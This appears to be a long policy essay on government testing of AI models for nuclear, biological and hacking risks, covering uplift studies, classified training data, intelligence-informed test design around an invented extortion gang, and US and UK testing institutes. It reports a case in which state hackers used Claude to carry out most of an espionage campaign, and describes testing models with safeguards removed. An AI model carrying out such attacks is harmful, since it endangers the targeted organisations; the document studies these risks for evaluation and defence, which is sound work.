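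Specialists in arms control have reached a similar view. In April 2026 more than 100 experts, including people from AI companies and the national laboratories, met at Asilomar in California to discuss AI in relation to nuclear and biological weapons. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), written after the meeting, says that companies may be the first to notice a new AI ability, but that judging when it becomes a concrete danger takes experts on weapons and conflict. It calls for a standing forum where companies and these experts decide together which abilities need closer scrutiny or limits. It also says that companies have often stopped short of restricting models that earn them money.

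Testers also have reasons to begin before anyone has seen a dangerous model. A secret test needs cleared staff, an approved computer system and an agreement with the developer. Nobody can arrange all of this in the week before a release. Early results also give testers a baseline for later models. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a test that finds a problem afterwards comes too late.

This is an argument for cheap insurance. Let *p* be the chance that some model would give a bomb maker decisive help, *q* the chance that a test would catch this and lead someone to prevent it, *H* the harm and *C* the cost of testing. Testing is worth its cost if *p* × *q* × *H* is greater than *C*. If the tests cost $10 million and the harm would be $1 trillion (both figures are invented), *p* × *q* only has to exceed one in 100,000.

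Critics seldom object to the cost. Some think *p* is tiny because fissile material is the real obstacle, and others think *q* is tiny because the tests reveal little. Critics can also reply that the same calculation would justify insuring against almost any catastrophe, and that the money might prevent more harm if governments spent it on guarding plutonium.

### The sceptics' evidence

Critics quoted by WIRED in October 2025 doubted that a chatbot gives a bomb maker any added help, and that much can be learned from the government's tests. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) provides the most detailed support for the first doubt. The year-long study examined how AI could affect the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for it, and Natasha Bajema had earlier worked for the Pentagon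 and the NNSA.

The researchers interviewed specialists, held a workshop and sent out a survey of about 150 questions. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions. Most agreed that narrow AI tools, built for a single task, could help with simulation and modelling in weapon design, given good data. They expected less from chatbots and similar tools, especially for specialised or classified designs. Across all three kinds of weapon, they broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser".

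Sceptics first point out that a model cannot produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and that making them takes large plants, a great deal of money and experienced staff. Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a nuclear weapons programme. Many of their experts also thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not put the answers into practice. Chatbots sometimes invent facts, and the people who most need the help are the least able to notice the errors.

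They add that tests of ability leave out motive. Most armed groups and many states keep to methods they already know, and groups usually find conventional weapons easier to get, use and control. A model that made nuclear weapons somewhat easier to design might therefore not change anyone's plans.

These answers are informed opinion, and no participant tried to do anything with a model. The researchers deliberately favoured people who advise governments, most of them from the United States and its allies. The answers date from 2025 at the latest, and Bajema and Zarka warn that rapid progress could soon overturn their assessment. Although they doubt that AI has changed the nuclear danger, they recommend measuring how capable many different frontier models are in areas relevant to these weapons and testing them frequently for uplift, which is close to what the NNSA was already doing.

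Studies of AI and biological weapons give a reason not to rely on old findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI written for policymakers, describes early uplift studies that found AI had little or no effect on tasks related to biological weapons. A later study found that models without safeguards gave substantially more help with stand-in tasks than the internet alone. The early studies were small, and the models they tested soon became outdated.

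The same survey covers nuclear weapons in much less detail. Its chapter on weapon risks is about biological and chemical weapons, and mentions nuclear risk only when describing Anthropic's thresholds. Some of its findings probably apply to nuclear weapons too. Relevant data are often classified, particularly on how states use AI, and researchers who run or publish a realistic study may break national security laws. Experts also still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled people faster or lets beginners do things they could not do before.

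### The Frontier Model Forum's way around the secrets

The Frontier Model Forum proposes instead testing whether a model helps someone get past the defences of a civilian nuclear site. In its January 2026 update, it argued that companies don't need weapon secrets if they study theft and sabotage at these sites, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting nuclear material.

The experts at the Forum's workshops said a model might piece together a site's weak points from scattered public documents, help plan an attack, or write convincing false messages to deceive staff. Civilian nuclear operators have long published a lot about safety. This was less risky when people had to request the documents and read them one at a time, but a model can go through the whole collection quickly. An attacker could use the same abilities against a dam or a chemical works, so a company that tests for attacks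 on infrastructure in general would already cover part of the nuclear case.

But shifting tests from bomb design to building security, as the update proposes, would not avoid the problem of secrecy. The update acknowledges that much of the important information on security procedures, weak points and likely attacks is sensitive or classified, and that companies without it will struggle to design tests or set thresholds.

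The exchange is still worthwhile, because a security expert could draw up an imaginary power station, with its own fences, guards and deliveries, and grade a model's plan against it without revealing anything about a real one. Testers of hacking ability do much the same with practice networks. Testers can't do this with the physics of a weapon, because a correct answer about invented physics shows nothing about whether a model knows the real physics. The Frontier Model Forum lists tests that need no classified information among its future work.

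Studying theft does not remove the question about design either. The Forum counts the theft of material that could go into a nuclear device among the worst outcomes, but the harm would depend partly on whether the thieves could make a device. If a model helped them get past the guards, their next obstacle would be the design knowledge that the Forum suggests leaving aside. The argument that material is the bottleneck is therefore weaker once material has been stolen.

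### Knowledge or material, and for whom

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different bomb makers in mind. The table draws mainly on Bajema and Zarka.

| Who wants the bomb | Main obstacles | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| A group with no state behind it | Getting material, then the skill to use it | Help in finding weak points at guarded sites; design help only after a theft |
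| A state starting a programme | Building plants, avoiding detection, inexperienced staff | Faster design, purchasing and manufacturing |
| An established nuclear power | Few, since it already has tested designs | Cheaper maintenance and production |

The sceptics are probably right about the main obstacle for a small group today, since a design is of little use without fissile material. An established nuclear power also gains little from a commercial model, because its own scientists know more.

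The state in the middle row is the hardest case for the sceptics because it can pay for plants and engineers, and can run experiments to find out which of a model's suggestions work. Bajema and Zarka thought that AI could help such a country sort through large technical collections, copy existing equipment and refine a design, particularly if it obtained private data. They also thought that AI combined with robots and 3D printing might shorten the work and make it harder to detect. Judge Warren worried about the same danger in the *Progressive* case, that a medium-sized country could save time by avoiding dead ends. A test that measures only how much a model helps beginners would miss this danger.

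An uplift study could in principle measure how much a model's knowledge helps. Teams with similar training would work on the same design problem, half of them with a model and half with only a library and ordinary software, and cleared experts would grade the results. The teams would assume they already had the fissile material, as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment did.

If a fifth of the teams without a model succeeded and half of those with one did, such a study would need about 40 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. If every team took three person-years, as the Livermore physicists did, the whole study would take 240 person-years. The participants would also need Q clearances. A practical study would have to break the problem into tasks of a few days, so it would not measure the difficulty of fitting the parts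 together.

Even a perfect study of this kind would not show whether anyone could get the material. For a state, intelligence agencies probably hold the best evidence, since they may know what a foreign programme has bought and where it is stuck. For a group, the best evidence would come from exercises at nuclear sites in which a team attacks a mock target with and without a model's help. If models greatly improved the attackers' results, material would be less of a barrier than the sceptics assume. If models made no difference, a government with limited money would have good reason to fund guards before it funded tests of chatbots.

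### Recall and derivation

A model can either recall a fact that was in its training text or derive it from other things it has learned. The distinction matters because commercial developers train their models mostly on public text, which should contain few nuclear secrets.

Bajema and Zarka stress that a model is only as good as its data, and that good data on weapon design are scarce, classified or out of reach for most countries. They see limited use for AI in states without such data. A critic can object to the NNSA's tests on the same grounds. If nobody gave the model any secrets, a reassuring result shows only that it lacked them, and the experts could have predicted that result without testing the model.

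A lack of secret training data does not by itself put protected information beyond a model's reach, because people have derived such information from public sources several times. One of them was John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student in 1976, who described himself, in a passage that Zhang and Henderson quote, as an average or below-average physics student. The three physicists at Livermore were able people, but they also had no secret data, and they produced a design that their laboratory counted as a success.

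Models have also reached results that were not in their training text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems built to assist scientists have rediscovered findings that researchers had made but not yet published. This closely resembles the situation a nuclear tester worries about, in which only a few people know the right answer. Mathematics provides an even clearer case. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and improve them step by step. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids of numbers, here complex numbers) with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method of this kind, from 1969. The method could not have been in the training text, because nobody had found it before.

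But in mathematics, a program can check whether a proposed method gives the right result. A model can therefore try thousands of wrong ideas and find one that certainly works, using only a computer. An engineer has to build something to find out whether a design works, and each failure uses up time and material.

A simulation can replace some of those experiments, but only to the extent that its numbers are right. Bajema and Zarka point out that designs that work on a computer often fail in practice because equipment is imprecise and real conditions vary, and that nuclear processes are especially sensitive to small errors. Countries with nuclear weapons learned many of the right numbers from experiments and test explosions, and they keep the results secret. Reasoning cannot always replace a measurement. In the varnish example, a model that knew enough chemistry could work out that the varnish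 needs heat and suggest a range of temperatures, but someone would still have to test the varnish on a boat to find the temperature that makes it last for years in seawater.

Missing data are weak evidence that a model lacks the theory of a weapon, and much better evidence that it lacks the measured details. How much protection the missing details give depends on the user. A state with laboratories could test a model's derivations, and a good set would be valuable even if half of them were wrong. A small group with stolen material and no means of testing would have to trust the model or give up.

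Cleared testers could measure how much a model derives rather than recalls. They would choose two sets of questions of similar difficulty, one about published facts and one about secrets that their reviewers had searched for in public sources and never found. A model that did well on the first set and failed the second would mostly be recalling, but if it did about equally well on both, it would be deriving, and the claim about missing data would be wrong even for weapons. The questions would have to require a written or numerical answer, because a model can guess a multiple-choice option.

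An undetected leak of the secret into the training text could spoil the result. Only someone who knew the secret could search for it, and few companies would want to hand over everything they train on. Researchers could avoid this problem with an open version of the test. For example, an aircraft maker could ask models to predict its unpublished measurements of a new alloy, then publish the predictions alongside the measurements. This would show how well models can do engineering without the data, though it would not measure their knowledge of bombs.

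Bajema and Zarka describe advances that would change their conclusion. Models that mastered the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology could play a dramatically larger role in weapon development, and models that matched human knowledge in every field might begin to advance science by themselves. AI could also take over some manual work as robots improve. When Bajema and Zarka published this, AI systems had already begun to find new results in mathematics. The sceptics' argument that AI lacks the necessary theory is therefore much weaker than their argument that weapon builders lack plutonium.

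### Training models on classified data

The argument that models lack the necessary data would not apply to a model trained on secrets. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defense official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, calls the change a significant leap.

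Models in classified systems could already read secret documents, but reading a document to answer a question does not change a model's weights, so someone who later copied the weights would not find the document in them. Training changes the weights, so the model can use what it has learned in later conversations without being given the document again. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* suggests that a model trained on classified data could give more accurate and detailed answers, for instance about situations resembling past events that the public has never heard of.

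Under the plan, companies would train a copy of a model in a data centre the government had approved for secret work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon meant to begin with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite pictures, to find out how well the models performed. Nothing public appears to show that training on secret data has begun.

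The largest change would be to the need-to-know rule. An agency can keep a document from an analyst who has no reason to read it, but it cannot easily withhold part of what a model has learned, because training spreads that knowledge across many of the same weights. Fortune (2026) describes a small industry that helps agencies use AI on secret data without exposing it to the wrong people, and training models on that data would make that harder. The agency could train the model to refuse certain users, but refusals sometimes fail. It could also train a separate model for each group with the same access, at much greater expense.

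The weights would become a secret worth stealing. A thief who copied them would not get every document word for word, but could question the model indefinitely. The company also could not take the trained copy back and sell it to the public.

Testers would then have to ask what a model gives away and to whom, as well as what it can do. They could measure leaks by planting invented facts in the training documents and having people without access try to extract them. The invented facts would not be secret, so the testers could report the failures to the company in full. This would largely solve the grading problem for leaks, but it would not show whether a model could combine real secrets into something more dangerous than any one of them.

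The examples in the reports are surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, not weapon designs. A model trained on such material would learn little about building a bomb. The Pentagon also could not simply add Restricted Data to the collection, because access to it depends on separate legal conditions. The plan matters to the nuclear argument mainly because people can no longer assume that AI models never learn from secrets.

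The choice of companies to do the training also matters. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Salem. After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it began moving its secret work to the others. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the move was about 90% complete, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. By then, military users of Maven, Palantir's software system, were working with models from OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI had stopped reporting nuclear tests of its models, and xAI's published policy was not to run any.

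## 2024 to May 2026: bringing intelligence on adversaries into model tests

How dangerous a model's knowledge is depends on who might use it, and people who argue about testing models for nuclear knowledge often have different users in mind. Intelligence agencies collect evidence on who those users are and what they cannot yet do. The British government in 2023 and the American government in 2024 began trying to use this evidence in tests of whether AI models could help with hacking or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

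### From an intelligence report to a test

One of the fuller accounts of how testers design such a test is *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The process begins with risk modelling, in which testers write down the steps that lead from someone's intention to real harm. They then look for a capability threshold, an ability that would remove a barrier on that path and should therefore trigger action. They build tasks to measure the ability and, ideally, decide before the test which results will count as crossing the threshold.

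The institute writes that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about particular paths to harm and the people who might follow them. An intelligence agency may know a group's intended targets, how skilled its members are and, usually most useful to a tester, at which step their attempts fail.

The group's skill also affects how testers should question the model. For testers worried about beginners, the institute recommends prompts a beginner would write, perhaps copied from recorded conversations with such users, because an expert's precise questions might get better answers and make the model look more helpful than a beginner would find it. Specialists also have to check that any proxy tests are suitable.

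### An invented group of hackers

Suppose a criminal gang called Magpie extorts money from bottling plants. It breaks into a plant's network, finds the computers that run the bottling line and locks them until the owner pays. Security companies have published reports on Magpie's deceptive emails and its locking software, because they find both on victims' computers. They have written little about its failed attacks, since a plant that never stopped working has little reason to call them in.

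A police informer inside Magpie can describe the failures. He reports that the gang tries to break into 25 plants a year and gets into the network at nine out of ten. But none of its members understands industrial equipment, and in nine break-ins out of ten they give up after two weeks without finding the right computers. When they find the computers, they lock them four times out of five.

The chance that an attempt succeeds is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 7.2%, which gives 1.8 successful attacks a year. The table shows what would happen if an AI model halved the gang's failures at one step and changed nothing else.

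| Step | Success rate now | Successful attacks a year with the model's help | What public reports contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 90% | 1.9 | Copies of the gang's emails |
| Finding the computers that run the line | 10% | 9.9 | Almost nothing |
| Locking them | 80% | 2.0 | Copies of the software |

A tester with only the public reports would probably ask the model to write persuasive emails and locking software. These are reasonable tasks, but even a perfect score would mean little extra danger from Magpie. A tester who has read the informer's account would build a practice network for an imaginary bottling plant and mainly test whether the model could help someone with ordinary computer skills and no factory experience find the right computers within two weeks. The two testers could rank a pair of models in opposite orders if one model was better at writing emails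 and the other at analyzing factory networks.

Next, officials have to choose a threshold. To double its successful attacks from 1.8 a year to 3.6, Magpie would have to find the right computers in 20% of its break-ins instead of 10%. If officials want safeguards on any model that could double the gang's successful attacks, they could set the threshold at success in 20% of practice runs. Testers would need roughly 80 runs to distinguish 20% from 10% reliably. If each run kept one person busy for two weeks, the test would take about three person-years, so testers would probably let the model work alone in most runs and use people in a few to check that the results were similar.

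The developer can then receive a version without the sources. US intelligence agencies call such a text a tearline, because it traditionally appeared below a line where the reader could tear the secret report. It must leave out Magpie's name, and also the two-week limit, because only members know when the gang gives up. The remaining text might read: "Test whether the model can help a user without industrial experience find the control computers in an unfamiliar factory network." The agency might add tasks on emails and locking software so that a leaked copy would not show where the gang has trouble.

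These changes make the text less useful to the developer. Without the time limit, its engineers may worry about a model that needs two months to find the computers, although Magpie would have given up long before then. The added tasks may also lead them to spend money on blocking emails that the gang can already write for itself.

### Biden's orders of October 2024

President Joe Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided this work among government agencies. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, was to lead unclassified tests of models before their release on all subjects except nuclear risk. Agencies with their own secrets were to run classified tests alongside the institute. Biden set each deadline as a number of days after October 24, 2024, which gives the dates below.

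| Who | What they had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Become able to run rapid classified tests of how far a misused model could speed up hacking operations | February 21, 2025 |
| Department of Energy, mainly through the NNSA | Seek to become able to run rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risk | February 21, 2025 |
| Department of Energy | Complete first nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it | April 22, 2025 |
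| AI Safety Institute | Seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release | April 22, 2025 |
| Energy and Homeland Security departments, with the AI Safety Institute | Draw up a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | May 22, 2025 |
| Department of Energy | Set up a pilot project with facilities for classified chemical and biological tests, and send the president a first yearly assessment of its nuclear tests | July 21, 2025 |

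The nuclear orders were the most detailed. Biden wanted facilities where testers could use both Restricted Data and "relevant classified threat information", so that they could draw on secrets both to choose questions and to check the answers. The department was to develop automated tests, a way for experts to question a model by hand, and the legal and technical means to move companies' models into these facilities quickly. The 30-day limit would have prevented the kind of delay that left the NNSA testing a model its maker was about to replace.

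Biden also told the department to test models in largely unmodified form and, where appropriate, after extra training that might improve their performance. A foreign state that stole a model's weights could give it such training, so testing only the commercial version could underestimate the danger. The yearly assessment was to recommend any action needed to prevent the unauthorized disclosure of Restricted Data. Officials evidently thought a model might disclose some, a possibility lawyers were still debating.

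For chemical and biological weapons, Biden first asked for a plan covering the scope and priority of the secret tests and ways to ensure that nobody mistook them for weapons development. An international treaty bans biological weapons, and a government that secretly studies how to make one easier to build could alarm other countries, even if it only wants to test an AI model. The Department of Homeland Security was to supply information on threats and help interpret the results.

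Two things limited the memorandum's effect. Biden gave orders only to agencies, so companies could refuse to take part, and every deadline in the table fell after he left office on January 20, 2025. No public record appears to show which deadlines the agencies met.

President Trump left the memorandum formally in force for more than sixteen months, then rescinded it on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls Biden's version outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and for making the military depend on single suppliers.

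Trump's memorandum gives agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence and joint red-teaming. Their stated purpose is to protect the companies' technology from theft and attack, not to find out what a criminal could do with it. The public text contains no order to test commercial models for nuclear, chemical or biological danger, though a classified annex was due by early September. Trump separately ordered the classified benchmark for hacking ability.

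Under a clause that may matter for Anthropic, agencies must end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the new policy, but they may grant exceptions of up to a year. Permitted reasons for an exception include testing arrangements and sharing threat intelligence, so an agency could stop buying a company's products and still test its models.

### TRAINS, the Action Plan and CAISI

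Within four weeks of Biden's memorandum, the AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security taskforce (TRAINS). Its first members came from the Pentagon (its digital and AI office and the NSA), the Energy Department and ten national laboratories, Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, and the National Institutes of Health, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, an announcement by the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

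Their task was to develop tests together, assess risks and run joint red-teaming exercises. The subjects included nuclear and biological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military abilities.

TRAINS brought together organizations that each had part of what a test like the one for Magpie requires. The NSA collects intelligence on foreign hackers, the laboratories employ weapon scientists, and the institute had a working relationship with AI companies. The first list of members did not include the FBI or the CIA, which collect much of the intelligence on criminals and terrorist groups. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, but NIST has not named those that joined later or described any test the taskforce produced.

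The Trump administration kept this arrangement. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, working with the models' developers and with agencies that understand weapons or hacking. The plan's rationale is that American models are the most advanced, so the dangers in them are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. On this view, testing a model helps the government prepare its defences even if the developer prevents all misuse of it.

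The plan also calls for agencies, including CAISI, to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. Testers could learn from such intelligence how soon an adversary will have a model as good as the one they are testing, but not what the adversary's hackers find difficult. The plan sets no dates for these steps and does not require the tests to be classified.

CAISI's own work was originally unclassified. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI tasks that included unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as hacking, biology and chemical weapons, according to a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026). On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also support testing in classified environments.

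These agreements let CAISI evaluate the companies' models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies may take part and give feedback through TRAINS. CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports.

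Developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, which solves the problem of refusals. Testing these models also reflects the threats that matter most to intelligence agencies, since a well-funded state may bypass the safeguards or steal the weights and remove them. Testers still have to run the ordinary version to learn what a less skilled user could get from it.

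By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It did not say how many, if any, had taken place on a classified system, or whether Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI had yet sent a model to one. Its earlier remit suggests that most of the evaluations were unclassified.

Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, wrote in a post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that technology companies could not carry out tests tied to national security and public safety on their own. That limit is real, because Microsoft can study how hackers attack its customers but has no informers inside a foreign intelligence service. A company in Microsoft's position also has other reasons to welcome government testing, including the protection it may offer if something goes wrong.

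Within weeks of the announcement, White House officials told CAISI to take it down and to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to people quoted in a Wall Street Journal article that appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally.

### What companies learn from their own users

AI companies hold evidence that intelligence agencies would find hard to get otherwise. A hacker who uses a commercial model types in his goals, the errors he runs into and the questions he can't answer. The company's record of the conversation can show where he got stuck, whether the model's answer helped and what he tried next. In Magpie's case, a few such conversations might have revealed the trouble with factory networks without an informer.

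The best-known case began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in some accounts. In November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations worldwide, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

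Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organizations and shared its findings with government agencies and other companies, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. It also built new classifiers to catch similar activity.

The 80% to 90% figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how much Claude increased the danger. State hackers could presumably have done much of the work themselves, more slowly. If they were limited by human labour, leaving 80% of it to a model would let the same staff attack five times as many targets, and leaving 90% would let them attack ten times as many. If they were limited by something else, such as the number of organizations worth spying on, the gain would be smaller. A tester would therefore learn more from comparing the number of targets per hacker with and without the model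 than from Claude's share of the work.

Anthropic later took a similar view of uplift. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, judges how much a model helped attackers by the speed, scale and depth of their operations. Anthropic concluded that faster and broader work at every stage of an attack is a greater danger than models writing new tools for exploiting software flaws, which is the main worry of many commentators. If Anthropic is right, a test that only asks a model to find and exploit flaws will miss much of the uplift, and testers need practice networks where a model must carry out a whole operation.

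The report covers suspected state hackers, criminals, propaganda institutions and spyware sellers, among others. Only one case, of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The evidence therefore comes mostly from weaker models than the ones governments are now testing.

Company reports have other gaps, because a company sees only its own customers and reports only those it has caught. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and warns that they are not typical. The most careful attackers may use a downloaded model, which leaves the developer with no record. Anthropic also decides what to pass on, sharing intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate". No agency appears to have said publicly that it built a test from such a report, so it is plausible but undocumented that governments use them in this way.

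### How Britain brings in its intelligence agencies

Britain placed its testers inside the government from the start, for much the same reason that Crampton gave. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argues that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. This is more convincing as a claim about threat models than as a general rule, since companies and private testers have measured models' knowledge of biology and hacking without secret information.

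The institute belongs to the science ministry, not to an intelligence agency. It has no power to regulate, does not certify models as safe and takes no responsibility for decisions to release them. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told the UK Parliament that the institute would work with security bodies including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The institute was also to set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal use of AI.

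UK AISI was also linked to GCHQ through Adam Beaumont, its interim director by mid-2026, who had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. Someone with that background knows what kinds of intelligence exist and whom to ask for them, which would be hard for an outside researcher to learn. By then the institute also had more than 100 technical staff.

The method is clearest in the work on crime. UK AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* explains that national security officials and specialists in serious crime directly inform the institute's approach. Its researchers identify the stages of a crime at which AI could help most, then build tests for those stages. Specialists pose as criminals in conversations with a model, and the researchers use what they learn from these conversations to improve the automated tests. The researchers also study anonymised records of how people use AI, which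 could reveal a type of misuse that no official had thought of.

The British system has one weak point that intelligence could help correct. The institute planned to begin with automated tests that take a few days, and to bring in experts only if the results were worrying. Full red-teaming and studies with human participants can take several weeks. But if the quick tests contained only tasks found in public reports, a model that was very good at Magpie's difficult step might never reach the experts. The institute lists such false negatives as an open question. A short automated task based on the informer's account would reduce the risk and add little work.

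Britain's institute receives £66 million a year. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that its American counterpart, CAISI, gets $10 million, about an eighth as much, and had no permanent leader in November 2026. It also reports that the centre now has a longer name, abbreviated CAISSI. The comparison leaves out whatever the NSA and the Department of Energy spend on secret tests. Neither country has published an example in which intelligence changed the design of a test.

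### When the intelligence is wrong or incomplete

Intelligence agencies sometimes seriously misjudge what an adversary can do. In October 2002, American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A model test based on a mistaken judgement like this would measure the wrong thing while appearing precise.

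Magpie's informer could be wrong too. Perhaps the gang finds the control computers in half its break-ins and usually leaves them alone because it expects the owner not to pay. A model that found them in one run out of five would then add little to what the gang can already do, and its developer would restrict it unnecessarily. Someone inside the gang might also lie.

Testers can allow for this by calculating the threshold under several assumptions. If they think Magpie's success rate at the difficult step is between 5% and 20%, the model would have to raise it to between 10% and 40% to double the number of attacks. Officials who are more worried about a missed danger than a false alarm would set the threshold at 10%. Testers can also start with a broad test and use intelligence only to add tasks, so that a bad report wastes some effort but does not leave a gap in the test.

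A harder problem is that agencies gather most of their information on groups they already watch, while a powerful model may help people who have never attacked anyone because they lacked the skill. These people have made no failed attempts for an informer to describe. Even without AI, agencies overlook dangerous groups. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had received little attention from American intelligence.

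Testers can partly make up for this by designing tests for types of people, such as a chemistry graduate working alone, as well as for named groups. Companies' records also help, because a newcomer who uses a commercial model appears in them before any agency has heard of him. Neither approach shows how many such people exist or what they want, so an agency can't tell a developer how likely the danger is.

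Sharing intelligence can also expose the person or method that produced it. A test task is more useful to the developer when it closely matches a problem a gang is actually having, but a gang member who sees such a task is also more likely to suspect an informer. An employee of the developer might leak the task, or the gang might notice that the model had suddenly begun to refuse one kind of question.

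An agency can reduce this risk by keeping the tasks and running the tests itself, which CAISI's agreements make easier. The developer then sends a copy of its model and receives only a finding, as Anthropic does from the NNSA. The agency can also delay its warning until the gang has other reasons to think the police are watching it. But a new model may come out every few weeks, so the developer may release the model in question before the warning arrives.

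## June to August 2026: a classified benchmark for hacking ability

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a way for the government to examine the strongest AI models before their developers release them. The government uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models it wants to examine. Developers can refuse, and most of the rules for those who agree are secret.

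### How the order came about

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* treats the order as a response to Mythos and other powerful models. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles hacking policy for the president, discussed Mythos with technology companies and trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that officials were then considering a narrower plan for the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments.

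An early draft of the order would have made review before release mandatory, and the version that Trump dropped in May gave the government 90 days. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, says technology leaders had already gathered at the White House for the signing when he dropped it. It is less certain who changed his mind. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website relaying reports by CBS News and Axios, names Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks among those who called him. It also reports that AI companies had asked for a window of 14 days. The White House has not confirmed either account.

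The signed order allows up to 30 days for review, which is long enough for automated tests and perhaps one round of expert red-teaming. A 14-day limit would have left time for little more than the automated tests. A 90-day review would have been hard to fit into the companies' schedules. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5 in June and its successor in September, so the review would have lasted about as long as the gap between the two models.

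### What the order contains

Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to build the classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework for working with developers. The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only has to be consulted.

A model above the benchmark's threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency. In the White House's text, "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, judging a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that the same official sets the standard and applies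 it, without anyone outside to catch mistakes.

The public text gives no score or description that a developer could use to tell whether its model is covered. It also limits the benchmark to "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that gave excellent advice on making a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or any other requirement to get permission before releasing a model. Trump gave up little by including this clause. Just Security, a legal website, argues that he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from Congress. But Congress could add one later. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that a mandatory system would need this kind of benchmark.

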